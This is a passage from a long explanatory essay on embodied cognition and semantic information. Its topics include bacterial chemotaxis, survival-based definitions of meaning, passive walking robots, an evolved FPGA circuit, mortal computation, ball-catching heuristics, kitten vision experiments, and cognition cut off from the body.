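In a follow-up, *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2024) investigated why the cells had so little information. They found that the limit was noise in the cell's own signaling, rather than the random arrival of molecules, as many biophysicists had thought since the 1970s. At a concentration of 1 micromolar, about 120,000 molecules of attractant reach the cell's sensor each second. For a cell swimming straight up the same gradient, this number rises by about 540 from one second to the next, while chance alone makes it vary by about 350. In very shallow gradients, the cells encode at most about 1% of the information that the arriving molecules carry. The figure rose to about 10%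 at a steepness of 0.4 per millimeter, where even a poor sensor can pick up the signal. The published version, which appeared in January 2026 as *E. coli chemosensing accuracy is not limited by stochastic molecule arrivals*, reaches the same conclusion.

The cells thus capture little of the available information but make good use of what they capture. Mattingly and colleagues suggest they may capture so little because a more precise sensor would use too much energy, or because detecting many chemicals over a wide range of concentrations limits precision. *An Investigation of the Channel Capacity of Bacterial Chemotactic Sensors* (2026) calculates that these bacterial sensors could in principle carry roughly 0.9 to 1.5 bits per second, about a hundred times what the cells acquire in shallow gradients.

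Robert Endres, a biophysicist at Imperial College London, doubts that the cells need more information. In *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits* (2026), he argues that their way of swimming protects them from noise. A cell that estimated the direction of the gradient would head the wrong way whenever the estimate was off. *E. coli* picks its directions at random and adjusts only how long it swims in each, so noise lengthens some runs and shortens others, and in shallow gradients these effects average out. This explains how a cell can make progress with a noisy sensor, but it doesn't show that a better sensor would be useless. In *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?* (2026), a commentary on the 1% finding, he reports that simulated cells able to use all the information in the arriving molecules drifted a few times faster.

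In the forager's terms, the disagreement is about whether *E. coli* is already on its plateau. The experiments can't settle this because they measured drift speed, not survival. A cell that climbs faster probably finds more food, but how much longer it lives or more it reproduces depends on where the food is and what else is competing for it.

### Choosing what counts as survival

The forager's 3.6 bits depend on choices the researchers made. Sowinski and colleagues call viability "endogenous," meaning that it comes from the system itself. Kolchinsky and Wolpert say almost the opposite, that the scientist analyzing the system determines the viability function. Both have a point, because the model's dynamics determine how long the forager lives, but the researchers chose to measure its lifetime.

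The length of time considered matters just as much. A bird's memory of the hiding places may contain a great deal of semantic information over a winter but none over one minute, because moving the bird to another forest does not change its chances of surviving that minute. Researchers have also chosen different kinds of system. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) applies the definition to an engineered drug delivery system, and *Exo-Daisy World* (2024) applies it to a model of an entire planet.

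Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest making these choices less arbitrary by searching for the systems and time periods with the most semantic information. This search might even detect agents automatically, so it is one possible way to draw an agent's boundary. They leave the details to future work, including which of their measures to maximize.

A harder problem is that living things do more than survive. Pacific salmon find the stream where they hatched partly by smell, swim up it, spawn and die. If viability means expected lifetime, the smell of the stream has negative value for a salmon, though little other information seems to matter more to it. The evolutionary account handles this case easily. A researcher could also switch the viability function from survival to reproduction, and *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) allows functions based on work or on a resource such as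 carbon or phosphorus. But the more freely researchers choose the function, the more it resembles the externally assigned goals that Kolchinsky and Wolpert wanted to avoid. They reply that survival is at least a precondition for nearly every other goal, but for salmon this is true only until they spawn.

The definition also has trouble distinguishing misinformation from accurate information that an agent uses badly. Kolchinsky and Wolpert count it as an advantage that information can have negative value, because a theory of meaning should allow for misrepresentation. But the mutant bacterium that swims away from food may sense the food's direction accurately and still respond to it badly.

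*Agentic Information Theory* (2025) avoids the problem of the salmon by defining semantic information without reference to survival. Under this definition, the average semantic information in a process equals the process's *statistical complexity*, which measures how much information the process stores. But the definition no longer accounts for whether the information matters to anyone.

### Systems that others keep running

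A chess program shows why Kolchinsky and Wolpert's definition of semantic information is too narrow. Suppose the system is the program and the computer that runs it, the environment includes the board, and the period is one game. If someone scrambled the link between the board and the program, so that the program received a random position before each move, it would play terribly. But the computer would keep running, because its power supply does not depend on the result of the game. The value of information is therefore zero, and by this definition the program has no semantic information about the position it is playing.

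The same is true of a language model during a conversation. If the user's question reached it as gibberish, its answer would be useless, but the servers would stay on. Over several years, however, customers may leave a model that gives bad answers, and its developer may then shut it down. Accurate information about users' questions would then help keep the model in service, and so would count as semantic. Customers becoming pickier would be enough to make this happen, without any change inside the model.

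It is also unclear what survival means for a language model. One model can run as thousands of copies, and its weights can sit unused on a disk for years and work again when someone loads them. By the measure of negative entropy, the file resembles the rock, since it persists without any information about its surroundings. Engineers could give a program a battery to keep charged or a budget to protect, and its information about power sockets or prices would then affect its survival. Its information about chess would matter only if winning earned it power or money.

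Most chess players would live just as long if they knew nothing about chess, yet few people would say that the position on the board means nothing to them. Someone who ties meaning to survival therefore can't easily conclude that the position has meaning only for the people who use the program, because the same argument would deny it meaning for most of them too. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's definition is better understood as a measure of how much a system's survival depends on what it knows. This measure is useful for bacteria and foragers, and it makes the causal claim precise. A low score for a language model shows that other people maintain it, but doesn't settle whether it understands anything.

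One proposal defines intelligence as the adaptive control of energy through information, or more fully, as the ability to use feedback to gather energy and direct it toward goals while keeping future options open. A hurricane releases far more energy than a beaver, but the beaver directs its energy much better. The definition also separates how good a system's decisions are from how much of its own upkeep it handles, so a language model could be highly intelligent and still depend on others for its electricity.

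The forum post *Rationalists are missing a core piece for agent-like structure* criticizes theories that describe an agent's inputs and outputs purely as information. People also take in energy through food and apply force with their muscles, which may be why the concept of energy comes naturally to them. *Bits per Joule*, also from online discussions of AI, describes measures of how much a system learns and how much control it gains for each joule it uses.

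Defining intelligence by energy works well for a beaver or a power company but less well for a mathematician, who can spend years on a proof and redirect almost no energy outside their own head. Supporters can reply that the proof is useful work toward a goal, but then most of what makes it intelligent is the goal and how hard it was to reach, and the amount of energy redirected doesn't measure either of these.

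## Work done by the body and the hardware

When a person walks, each leg swings forward partly under its own weight, like a pendulum, so the brain doesn't have to guide it throughout the swing. A well-proportioned body can therefore make walking easier to control and reduce the energy it takes. To find out how much the body contributes, engineers have built legs that walk with no brain and no motor.

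### Legs that walk downhill by themselves

A passive walker is a set of legs connected by free hinges that walks down a gentle slope without motors, sensors or a computer. *Powered bipedal robots based on unpowered walking toys* (Collins, Ruina and colleagues, 2004) traces such machines back to toys from 1888. The Wilson Walkie, a toy from 1938, had stiff legs and curved feet and waddled like a penguin. In the late 1980s the aeronautical engineer Tad McGeer built a walker with knees, which looked remarkably human from the side. Its four legs moved in two pairs to keep it from toppling sideways.

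In each step, the walker tips forward over its standing leg while the other leg swings through, straightens at the knee and lands. The landing is a small collision that uses up energy, and going downhill replaces it. A walker going too fast loses more energy at each landing than the slope supplies, and one going too slowly loses less, so the walker's speed settles where the two amounts match. Slopes of about 2° to 10° are enough in practice. One of these machines, the Tinkertoy, can't stand still without falling over but keeps its balance while walking.

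A small amount of power can replace the slope. *Efficient bipedal robots based on passive-dynamic walkers* (Collins, Ruina and colleagues, 2005) describes three robots, built at Cornell University, MIT and the Delft University of Technology, that walk on level ground. At the start of a step, the Cornell robot's motors are all off. One leg swings forward, and a latch locks its knee when it straightens. When switches under that foot detect that it is about to land, the controller releases a spring in the rear ankle, which pushes off. A small motor then rewinds the spring, the rear knee unlocks, and the rear leg swings forward.

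The program that runs this cycle is 68 lines long. The sensors send it about 20 bits per step, of which only about seven concern the outside world, indicating when a foot touches the ground. (The 2004 version of the paper put the total at around 10 bits.) The shapes and weights of the robot's parts mostly determine its speed and the path of its joints, neither of which the program sets. The team tried feet of various shapes and stiffnesses, and only one kind worked. Someone who read all 68 lines would still not know how the robot walks, which supports the explanatory claim, at least for walking.

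### The cost of transport

Engineers compare the efficiency of walkers, cars and animals by their *cost of transport*, the energy they use divided by their weight times the distance they travel. The result has no units. For a machine moving at a steady speed, it equals power divided by weight times speed. The Cornell robot has a mass of 12.7 kilograms and used 11 watts while walking at 0.44 meters per second, so its cost of transport was

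11 / (12.7 × 9.81 × 0.44) = 0.20

A person walking at a comfortable pace has about the same cost, as measured by oxygen consumption. Collins and colleagues estimated 3.2 for Asimo, a 52-kilogram humanoid that Honda had built. Their estimate was rough. They took the capacity of Asimo's battery and the claim that it could walk at 1.6 kilometers per hour for half an hour, and assumed that this would empty the battery. (These rounded figures actually give about 3.4.)

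The *mechanical* cost of transport counts only the work that the motors or muscles do. It leaves out energy lost as heat in the motors and energy used by computers.

| Walker | Total cost of transport | Mechanical cost of transport |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Cornell robot | 0.2 | 0.055 |
| Asimo (estimated) | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Delft robot | 5.3 | 0.08 |
| MIT robot | 10.5 | Not given |

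A robot whose body needs little energy to walk can still use a lot of energy overall if its controller is inefficient. The Delft and MIT robots also had bodies based on passive walkers, yet they used more energy than Asimo for their weight and the distance they walked. The Delft robot ran on compressed gas and lost most of the gas's energy in reducing its pressure. The MIT robot weighed only 2.75 kilograms and carried a 700-megahertz Pentium computer, which used a lot of power for such a light, slow machine.

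Asimo could start and stop, turn, step sideways, climb stairs, avoid obstacles, stand on one foot, shake hands and talk, while the Cornell robot could only walk forward. Even at its best, the Cornell robot walked successfully on only about 30% of attempts. Most failures happened because the person launching it had not given it the right start, and about one part broke per day of testing. The sixteenfold difference in energy efficiency is therefore partly due to the Cornell robot being built for one task and Asimo for many.

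The MIT robot was more versatile because it learned to control its ankles by trial and error. It could start, stop, steer and walk backward. It learned in 10 to 20 minutes on the real robot, without simulation. Before learning, its controller sent no useful commands, but its body could already walk down a ramp, so learning only had to adapt that gait.

### Does a walking machine compute?

Some researchers call the body's contribution "morphological computation" because the shape of the body does work that a controller would otherwise do. *The implications of embodiment for behavior and cognition* (2012) attributes the efficiency of powered passive walkers to a carefully designed body and a minimal controller that "piggybacks" on the body's motion.

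In *The body is not there to compute* (2025), the roboticist Matej Hoffmann objects to the word "computation." He argues that a passive walker is "pure physics walking." Nobody designed it to compute, and anyone who says it computes anyway may have to say the same of everything that obeys physical laws. He accepts that a few bodies do compute. Researchers have used networks of springs and soft, octopus-like arms to carry out specific calculations, but he considers these demonstrations rather than practical technology. *Quantifying Morphological Computation* (2013) defends the term for passive walkers on the grounds that engineers built them to reproduce what the human body contributes to walking.

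Both sides agree that a good body simplifies control, and they disagree mainly about whether to describe the body's contribution as computation. This matters for the constitutive claim because a leg that computes is a candidate for being part of a cognitive process, whereas a leg that only simplifies control has a causal role. Measurements of power use and code length are compatible with both descriptions.

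Walking may not be cognition. A fully passive walker has no sensors and selects no actions, so it isn't an agent, and what is true of its knees may not be true of planning a route or playing chess. The walkers do show that complicated behavior is poor evidence of a complicated controller. Simon made the same point about an ant on a beach, but he attributed the complexity of the ant's path to the beach, while much of the complexity of a walker's gait comes from its legs.

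### Learned control and the limits of the body

Many recent humanoids have motors at all their main joints and controllers that learn by trial and error in simulation. In *Push the Limit*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a controller on 32,768 simulated robots at once, which took eight graphics processors about 15 hours. Without further training, the controller ran a real robot 1.8 meters tall over 100 meters in 14 seconds. Results in simulation can closely match reality. In *SPRINT* (2026), a smaller humanoid, the Unitree G1, was told to run at 3 meters per second and averaged 2.97 in simulation and 2.93 on real ground.

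Other humanoids are faster still. China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026) reports that only six teams finished Beijing's 2025 half-marathon for robots, all in more than two and a half hours. In April 2026 the winning robot finished in 50 minutes 26 seconds, almost seven minutes faster than the human record, and found its own way around the course. ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026) reports that in August 2026 another robot ran 100 meters in 8.86 seconds, compared with Usain Bolt's record of 9.58. The robot then hit the padded barrier at the finish and fell. Dennis Hong, a roboticist at UCLA, said that harder questions remain, such as whether robots can stop safely, notice unexpected obstacles and recover from mistakes.

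A controller for a legged robot can learn in simulation, without a physical body. But the simulation includes the masses, joints and motor limits of a particular robot, so the controller still learns to move that robot's body. Only researchers who count a simulated body as embodiment will call this embodied learning.

In *Scalable and General Whole-Body Control for Cross-Humanoid Locomotion*, Xue, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained one controller for many bodies. They varied the proportions, masses and joints of a simulated humanoid, checking that each variant was physically possible, so the controller trained on bodies with 12 to 32 working joints. It then controlled seven different real humanoids without retraining. On twelve simulated humanoids, it performed about 85% as well as controllers trained for each robot. The 15% gap is a rough measure of what a controller gains by specializing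 in one body. With some extra training on a particular robot, the general controller performed up to 10% better than the specialist.

This is good evidence that control can be largely separated from any one body. The controller does get some information about its current body, including which joints it can move, and it needed experience with many bodies to learn to use this information.

The body still limits what a controller can achieve. When the robot trained by Huang and colleagues ran at top speed, its hips and knees used about 99% of the available torque, and raising the torque limits in simulation made it faster. A smaller robot with weaker motors, trained in the same way, took 22 seconds to run 100 meters. Running so close to the limit also left the larger robot little torque for recovering from a push. In simulation, it recovered from every push when running at 5.5 meters per second,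 but from only 56% of backward pushes at 6.5 meters per second.

The passive walkers' efficiency is still hard to match with learned control. In *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion*, Choi, Kim and Kim (2026) measured the Unitree G1's mechanical cost of transport while it walked forward. The cost was 0.581 with ordinary training and 0.436 with their best method, which is about eight times the Cornell robot's 0.055. The comparison is unfair to the G1 because its figure also includes energy that its joints absorb, and because it walked much faster and could also walk sideways and backward.

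Their method borrows from passive walkers. Early in training, they tilted gravity in the simulation by 5°, as if the robot were walking downhill, and rewarded it for continuing to move while its motors did little work. They then removed the tilt and the extra rewards. In simulations of forward walking, this reduced the mechanical energy used by 7% to 15%, depending on speed. The controller had apparently learned movements on the slope that were still useful on flat ground. In a separate test, they kept the tilt throughout training, and the robot used more energy at every speed. On the real robot, the method reduced the energy used to walk forward by 16% when training also rewarded the robot for moving like a person. Without that reward, the reduction was only 4.5%, which was within the variation between trials.

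Better control can also save a lot of energy without any change to the body. In *ECO* (2026), a humanoid robot called BRUCE walked at similar speeds with three controllers. Compared with the controller that had learned under an explicit energy limit, one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning used about 2.3 times as much motor energy, and one that repeatedly planned its movements with a model of the robot used about six times as much.

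### A circuit that relied on its chip's physics

The physical properties of hardware can help perform a computation. In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used artificial evolution to design an electronic circuit on a real chip. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections a computer can change. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes the experiment, which used a 10-by-10 corner of the grid. The circuit had to distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone and signal which it was by setting its output to 0 or 5 volts.

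Telling the two tones apart is easy with a clock, which can time the incoming waves. Thompson provided no clock and no parts outside the chip. Each cell reacted within five billionths of a second, while one wave of the slower tone lasted a thousandth of a second, at least 200,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible.

A string of 1,800 bits described each possible circuit. Thompson's program began with 50 random strings, loaded each onto the chip and played the chip five bursts of each tone. A circuit scored well if its average output voltage differed between the tones. The program kept the best string unchanged and made 49 new ones by combining and randomly altering existing strings, using those with higher scores more often. It then tested the new generation in the same way.

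The best circuit in the first generation put out 5 volts regardless of its input. After 220 generations, the best one mostly copied its input. By generation 3,500, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope, apart from rare spikes that disappeared by about generation 4,100. Thompson let the program run to generation 5,000, and the experiment took two to three weeks.

Thompson then tried to find out which cells mattered. He traced every wire that could lead to the output and found that about half of the cells and connections had no path to it. He also held cells at fixed values to see whether performance suffered. The circuit needed only 32 cells, but some of these had no path to the output. Fixing the value of one such cell badly damaged performance. Thompson suggested that these cells were affecting their neighbors through the power supply or electromagnetic fields, but he did not establish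 which.

The circuit was sensitive to temperature because it could measure time only through the physical behavior of its parts, which varies with heat. It worked perfectly over a range of about 10°C, the range the chip had experienced during the experiment. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C or cooled it to 23.5°C, the output for one of the tones occasionally flickered to the wrong voltage.

Moving the circuit to a different part of the same chip reduced its score by about 7%. Another circuit from the final generation scored within 0.1% of perfect in the new location, and after 100 more generations of evolution, performance there was perfect again.

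*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes, gives a more dramatic version in which the circuit worked only at the laboratory's temperature and exploited quirks of one chip. Thompson's own results are milder, and his paper doesn't report a test on a second chip. Later work makes dependence on an individual chip plausible. In *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999), the frequencies of evolved circuits varied with temperature and with the piece of silicon they ran on. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* reports a successful repeat of Thompson's experiment on newer hardware.

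A wiring diagram of Thompson's circuit is not enough to explain what the circuit does, as it would be for an ordinary digital circuit, because the diagram leaves out some of the interactions the circuit needs. This strongly supports the explanatory claim at the level of hardware.

### How engineers separate software from hardware

Digital circuits are predictable because engineers suppress the kinds of interaction that Thompson's circuit relied on. The transistors in a logic gate can produce a continuous range of voltages, but engineers keep the voltages near the two levels that count as 0 and 1 and use a clock to wait until each signal has settled. As Thompson describes, engineers also divide a design into parts small enough to understand, and they restrict how those parts can affect each other.

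Every processor has an instruction set, a specification of the basic operations it can carry out. Two processors with very different circuits can run the same program if they implement the same instruction set. In *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, Kleiner (2024) calls the instruction set the boundary between software and hardware.

A chess program plays the same move on a phone and a laptop because engineers worked hard to make that possible. This weakens the argument from software to minds. Moving programs between computers shows that a computation can be independent of its material, but not that computations in nature are. Evolution had no obvious reason to make one animal's brain able to run what another animal had learned.

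Separating a computation from the physics of its hardware takes extra energy and parts. A digital chip uses thousands of transistors to multiply two 16-bit numbers. A single resistor can also multiply, since the current through it equals the voltage times its conductance, and currents that meet in a wire add up. Computing with such physical effects could bring chips closer to Landauer's bound, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. But no two resistors are exactly alike, and their properties change with temperature. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) also reports that using the hardware's physics saves energy but exposes the computation to manufacturing differences.

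Thompson thought his circuit used much less silicon than a human designer would need for the same task, though he admitted that a brilliant designer might prove him wrong. His circuit also performed only one simple task, so it is weak evidence of how much silicon a larger system could save.

### Computation that dies with its hardware

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, suggested in 2022 that AI systems might be built without separating software from hardware. A system could learn directly on an imprecise device and adapt to its irregularities, even unknown ones. In a passage that Kleiner quotes, Hinton wrote that the learned values would then be "only useful for that specific hardware instance." He called this *mortal computation*, because the computation could not outlast the hardware. Ordinary software is immortal in this sense, because a copy of a model's weights works on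 any suitable machine.

The only way a mortal system could pass on what it had learned would be to teach another device, for example by training it to imitate the system's answers. This would take time, and the imitation would probably be imperfect. Thompson's circuit was partly mortal, because a copy in a new location worked almost as well but needed some further evolution to work perfectly.

Later work has developed Hinton's idea, mostly in theory. *Mortal Computation* (2023) argues that artificial general intelligence may require it and that it could reduce AI's environmental impact. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* points out that the learning methods best suited to such hardware do not necessarily perform as well on digital computers as backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks. Researchers may therefore need to build the specialized hardware to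 find out how good these methods are.

Kleiner distinguishes two ways to understand mortal computation. It could be ordinary computation whose details an outside programmer doesn't fully know, or it could use physical properties that go beyond what any standard computer program can do. In the first case, someone who measured the hardware carefully enough could copy the computation.

Kleiner also argues that if consciousness is a computation, it must be a mortal one. A program consists of basic operations from an instruction set, so anything that carries out the same computation must be able to perform those operations. Some conscious animals presumably can't, so their consciousness can't be a program. But a circuit built only to add can do the same addition as a program without being programmable, and a brain might perform one computation without being able to run others. Kleiner accepts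 that ordinary computers might still be able to realize a mortal computation.

Thompson's experiment gives no reason to think that a standard computer couldn't simulate his circuit. A functionalist can therefore say that the circuit's function is still a pattern, but a more detailed one than the wiring diagram shows. However, the simulation would have to include the chip's temperature and whatever links the unconnected cells to their neighbors, and before the experiment no one had a reason to include either in a description of the circuit.

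## Perceiving by acting, and brains cut off from the world

Well-shaped legs can make walking easier to control. Movement can also make some problems of perception easier, because a moving agent changes what it sees and can use the change. The best-studied example is a baseball or cricket fielder running to catch a high ball.

### A rule for catching a ball

Suppose that the fielder already stands where the ball will land, and ignore air resistance. The ball starts at eye level, travels horizontally at a constant speed *v* and returns to eye level after a time *T*. At time *t* its height above eye level is ½*gt*(*T* − *t*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, and its horizontal distance from the fielder is *v*(*T* − *t*). The tangent of its elevation angle *α* is the height divided by the distance, so *T* − *t* cancels out:

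tan *α* = *gt* / (2*v*)

The tangent therefore rises at a steady rate. For a ball with a horizontal speed of 20 meters per second, it grows by 0.245 every second.

The rise is uneven if the fielder stands in the wrong place. Suppose the same ball stays in the air for three seconds. If it will land 6 meters in front of the fielder, the tangent grows by 0.213 in the first second but only 0.164 in the next. If it will land 6 meters behind, the tangent grows by 0.289 and then 0.412. A fielder who sees the rise slowing down should run forward, and one who sees it speeding up should run back. If the first fielder ran forward at 2 meters per second, they would reach the ball on time, and the tangent would rise by a steady 0.223 per second.

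The tangent can rise at any steady rate. If it always equals *ct* for some fixed rate *c*, the ball's height always equals *ct* times its distance from the fielder. When the height falls to zero, *ct* is still above zero, so the distance must also be zero. The fielder therefore reaches the ball without having to work out where it will land.

The physicist Seville Chapman proposed this rule in 1968, wrongly believing that air resistance hardly affects a baseball, when it can shorten a well-hit ball's flight by up to 40%. But the argument about *ct* doesn't depend on the shape of the ball's path, and *How to catch a cricket ball* (1993) showed that the rule generally works whatever the air resistance. The ball must be approaching the fielder before he starts to run, and he must be fast enough to keep the rise steady.

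### What fielders do

According to *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is*, the older explanation is that fielders simulate the ball's flight in their heads, run to the predicted landing point and wait. McLeod and Dienes (1996) tested this in *Do Fielders Know Where to Go to Catch the Ball* by filming six skilled fielders. A bowling machine 45 meters away fired about 50 balls at each fielder, some fast enough to go over the fielder's head and others slow enough to fall short.

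Unless they had only a meter or two to cover, the fielders were still moving when they made the catch, rather than waiting at the landing point. They ran at a speed that kept the tangent's acceleration close to zero. In a sample of 42 successful catches, only three showed a statistically reliable departure from a steady rise in the tangent. McLeod and Dienes then fired balls at a steeper angle, so that they landed at a similar distance but took longer to get there. The fielder ran more slowly and again arrived with the ball, although he could have used the extra time to wait at the landing point if he had known where it was.

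Real balls obey the laws of physics, so a fielder who predicts the flight well and one who follows a good rule will run to much the same place. Philip Fink, Patrick Foo and William Warren therefore used virtual balls, some of which followed physically impossible paths. According to Brown University (2010), twelve college baseball and softball players wore headsets and chased the balls around a space 40 feet square. Their movements fitted Chapman's rule better than they fitted either mental simulation of the flight or a rival rule, in which fielders run so that the ball's image appears to travel in a straight line.

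Fielders' mistakes also support Chapman's rule. Professional infielders sometimes stagger about under a ball hit almost straight up. McBeath, Nathan and colleagues (2008), in *Paradoxical pop-ups*, calculated that heavy backspin on such a ball makes the air push it backward as it rises and forward as it falls, so its path can come to a sharp point at the top or even loop. A simulated fielder following the rule runs one way and then the other, much as real infielders do.

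### Could fielders be predicting after all?

An agent that predicts can look as if it is following a rule. Belousov, Neumann and colleagues (2016), in *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies*, simulated a catcher with an internal model of how balls and bodies move. Its view of the ball was noisy, especially away from the center of its gaze. At every step it planned the movements that best balanced the chance of a catch against effort, made the first one, then looked again and replanned.

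Nobody programmed this catcher to keep any angle steady, but when it had time to watch the ball throughout the flight, the tangent rose at an almost constant rate, and its running also fit three other rules psychologists had proposed. Predictions about a distant ball are uncertain, so a good planner keeps the ball in view and corrects its course. The players' smooth running is therefore weak evidence that they have no inner model.

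The two accounts differ when a fielder has to look away from the ball. In another simulation, the ball flew over the catcher's head, and running backward was too slow to reach it. The catcher turned away, sprinted, and looked back at the ball near the end. The rules failed to describe this run, which depended on prediction. Some outfielders do the same, most famously Willie Mays in the 1954 World Series, although Brown University suggests that Mays may also have been lucky.

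Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*, distinguished between the accounts by changing gravity. Eleven people chased balls in virtual reality under normal gravity and under gravity 10% stronger or weaker. Chapman's rule does not use a value for gravity, but predicting how long a ball will stay up requires one. The participants' paths changed with gravity in a way that a controller based on the rule could not reproduce, even with extra adjustable parameters. A predictive model fitted the paths well when it weighted simulated gravity at 81% and Earth's gravity at 19%.

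The task may have encouraged prediction, however, because the ball vanished after 90% of its flight and participants had to press a button when they thought it had come down. The predictive model also updates its estimate continually from what the runner sees, which makes it very different from the old idea of running to a spot and waiting. Under normal gravity, its predictions are nearly indistinguishable from the rule's.

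A fielder must also first judge whether the ball is catchable at all, and Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017) concluded in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach* that these judgments don't come from Chapman's rule. Márquez and Treviño (2026), in their review *Mechanisms of Visuomotor Interception*, describe interception as a continuous mixture of prediction and correction.

On either account, the fielder's path can be explained only as part of a loop in which running changes what the fielder sees, which in turn changes how the fielder runs. This supports the explanatory claim, but it doesn't show that the fielder has no internal model of the ball.

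### One kitten walks and another rides

The fielders already knew how to see and run. In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein asked whether an animal must move itself to learn to use its eyes. They raised ten pairs of kittens, keeping eight of the pairs in darkness until one kitten in each was strong enough, at 8 to 12 weeks old, to pull a small carousel.

The pair then spent three hours a day inside a striped drum and went back to the dark between sessions. One kitten walked around in a harness at one end of a pivoting bar. The other sat in a gondola at the other end, and chains and pulleys gave it the same turns and movements. Both kittens saw much the same changing stripes, but only one caused the changes by walking.

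After some days, the walking kittens put out their paws when lowered toward a surface and blinked at approaching objects, but the passengers did not. Held and Hein also placed the kittens on a narrow bridge over a sheet of glass, with a floor just below the glass on one side and far below it on the other. The walking kittens always stepped down on the shallow side, while the passengers chose more or less at random. The passengers weren't blind, since their pupils reacted to light and their eyes followed moving objects. After two days of running free in a lighted room, they passed the tests too.

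The usual conclusion is that an animal must connect what it sees with its own movements, not just see the world move. But a kitten that rode with nothing to do may have paid less attention. In 1988 Richard Walk and colleagues reported that kittens held still could learn to avoid a drop if they had something interesting to watch, such as moving toy cars. A 1970 experiment by Hein, Held and a colleague suggests that attention is not the whole explanation. Each kitten used one eye while it walked and the other while it rode, and later it could guide its movements only with the eye it had used for walking.

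The tests also measured the kittens' behavior, so a passenger might have seen the drop without knowing how to place its paws. The experiments are therefore good evidence that self-produced movement helps kittens learn to guide their bodies by sight, but weaker evidence that they need it to see depth. They provide little evidence about whether a cat that has already learned must keep moving to see.

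### Thinking about things that are not there

Someone planning next year's holiday cannot look at it the way a fielder looks at the ball. In 1994 the philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio called such problems "representation-hungry". Some involve things that are absent or may never exist, as in remembering, planning and imagining. Others involve things that share no visible feature, such as all the objects that belong to the Pope. In both cases the thinker seems to need something in the head to stand in for what the senses cannot supply.

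This is a serious problem for theorists who want to explain all cognition without inner representations. They include many ecological psychologists, who follow Gibson, and many enactivists, who start from the activity of living things. *Convergently Emergent* (2020) describes how each group accuses the other of neglecting one side of the relationship between agent and environment, because ecological psychologists concentrate on the environment and enactivists on the agent.

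Kiverstein and Rietveld (2018), in *Reconceiving representation-hungry cognition*, combine the two approaches to answer the objection. In one of their examples, a man at work has to catch the 17:30 train home. The train is across town and hasn't arrived yet, but he can act on his plan to catch it by looking at his watch, leaving the office on time, locking the door and taking his usual route. Each step responds to something present in his surroundings. They see planning as the same kind of skill as picking up a cup, exercised over a longer time and supported by clocks, timetables and habits.

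The example shows how surroundings can reduce what a person has to keep in mind. The man still has to keep something in mind, because he has to connect the position of the watch's hands with a train he cannot see. The watch and the timetable also stand in for absent things, although they are outside his head.

Kiverstein and Rietveld take a harder case from the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro, in which a man pictures his childhood home in New Jersey, down to the Jimi Hendrix poster on his bedroom wall. Nothing around him has to prompt or support the image. They reply that he is re-enacting what he used to do when he looked around the room. In their view, seeing the poster was a skilled activity that involved no inner representation, so pretending to see it doesn't involve one either.

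Critics object that he needs an inner model to guide the pretense, now that the poster is gone. Kiverstein and Rietveld answer that his old readiness to act is enough, because years of living in the house tuned it to the layout. But this readiness does much of what they say a representation does. They define a representation as a state that stands in for something absent and can be inaccurate, and they give the example of someone who remembers green walls as blue. If a re-enactment can be inaccurate in that way, it is hard to see what else it would need to count as a representation.

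Their account could still be right about where the ability comes from and what it is made of. An inner stand-in might consist largely of old habits of looking and moving rather than pictures or sentences. Kiverstein and Rietveld admit they haven't covered every case and offer only a brief sketch of abstract thought, which they trace to children's training in the use of language.

### Dreaming and paralysis

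Dreaming is a form of imagination that happens with little input from the world. During the stage of sleep with the most vivid dreams, the brain blocks most signals from the senses and most commands to the muscles, yet people experience places, conversations and movement. Some can also do arithmetic. In 2021 Karen Konkoly and colleagues asked questions such as "8 minus 6" to sleeping people who knew they were dreaming. The sleepers had agreed beforehand to answer by moving their eyes or face. They answered 29 of 158 questions correctly and didn't respond to most of the rest. However, the correct answers also show that sleepers aren't completely cut off from the world.

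Paralysis removes movement but leaves the senses. In 1947 the anesthesiologist Scott Smith let colleagues paralyze him completely with a form of curare while they kept him breathing. Afterward he could report what they had said and done. Locked-in syndrome, usually caused by a brainstem stroke, can leave people able to move only their eyes, and some have dictated books by blinking.

These cases refute the claim that a person can think or perceive only while moving, but not the enactive view as Newen and Gallagher define it, which refers to abilities or dispositions to act. Smith's brain still had whatever it uses to control a hand, even though the drug had cut the link to his muscles. Defining the enactive view this way makes it more plausible but harder to test, since almost any adult brain will have such dispositions.

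These cases also don't show that anyone could have developed the same abilities without a body or a world. People who lose their sight after about the age of seven usually still see in their dreams, while people blind from birth usually don't. Seeing in a dream therefore apparently depends on some years of earlier sight, even though it requires no light at the time. The causal claim that thought needs a world can mean that thought needs one in order to develop, or that it needs one every time it happens, and the evidence for the first is much better.

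### Cortex cut off by surgery

Dreamers and paralyzed people keep at least some connections between the brain and the rest of the body. In 2020 the philosopher Tim Bayne and the neuroscientists Anil Seth and Marcello Massimini asked whether there could be "islands of awareness," conscious experience in brain tissue that receives no signals from the world or the body and sends none out. They suggested looking for such islands in people who have had a hemispherotomy.

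In this operation, which treats severe epilepsy, surgeons disconnect the diseased part of the cortex, often an entire hemisphere, but leave it in the skull with its blood supply. The patient can report what the other hemisphere experiences, but no one can question the isolated side. It gets energy and oxygen but almost no information, apart from signals about smell in some patients.

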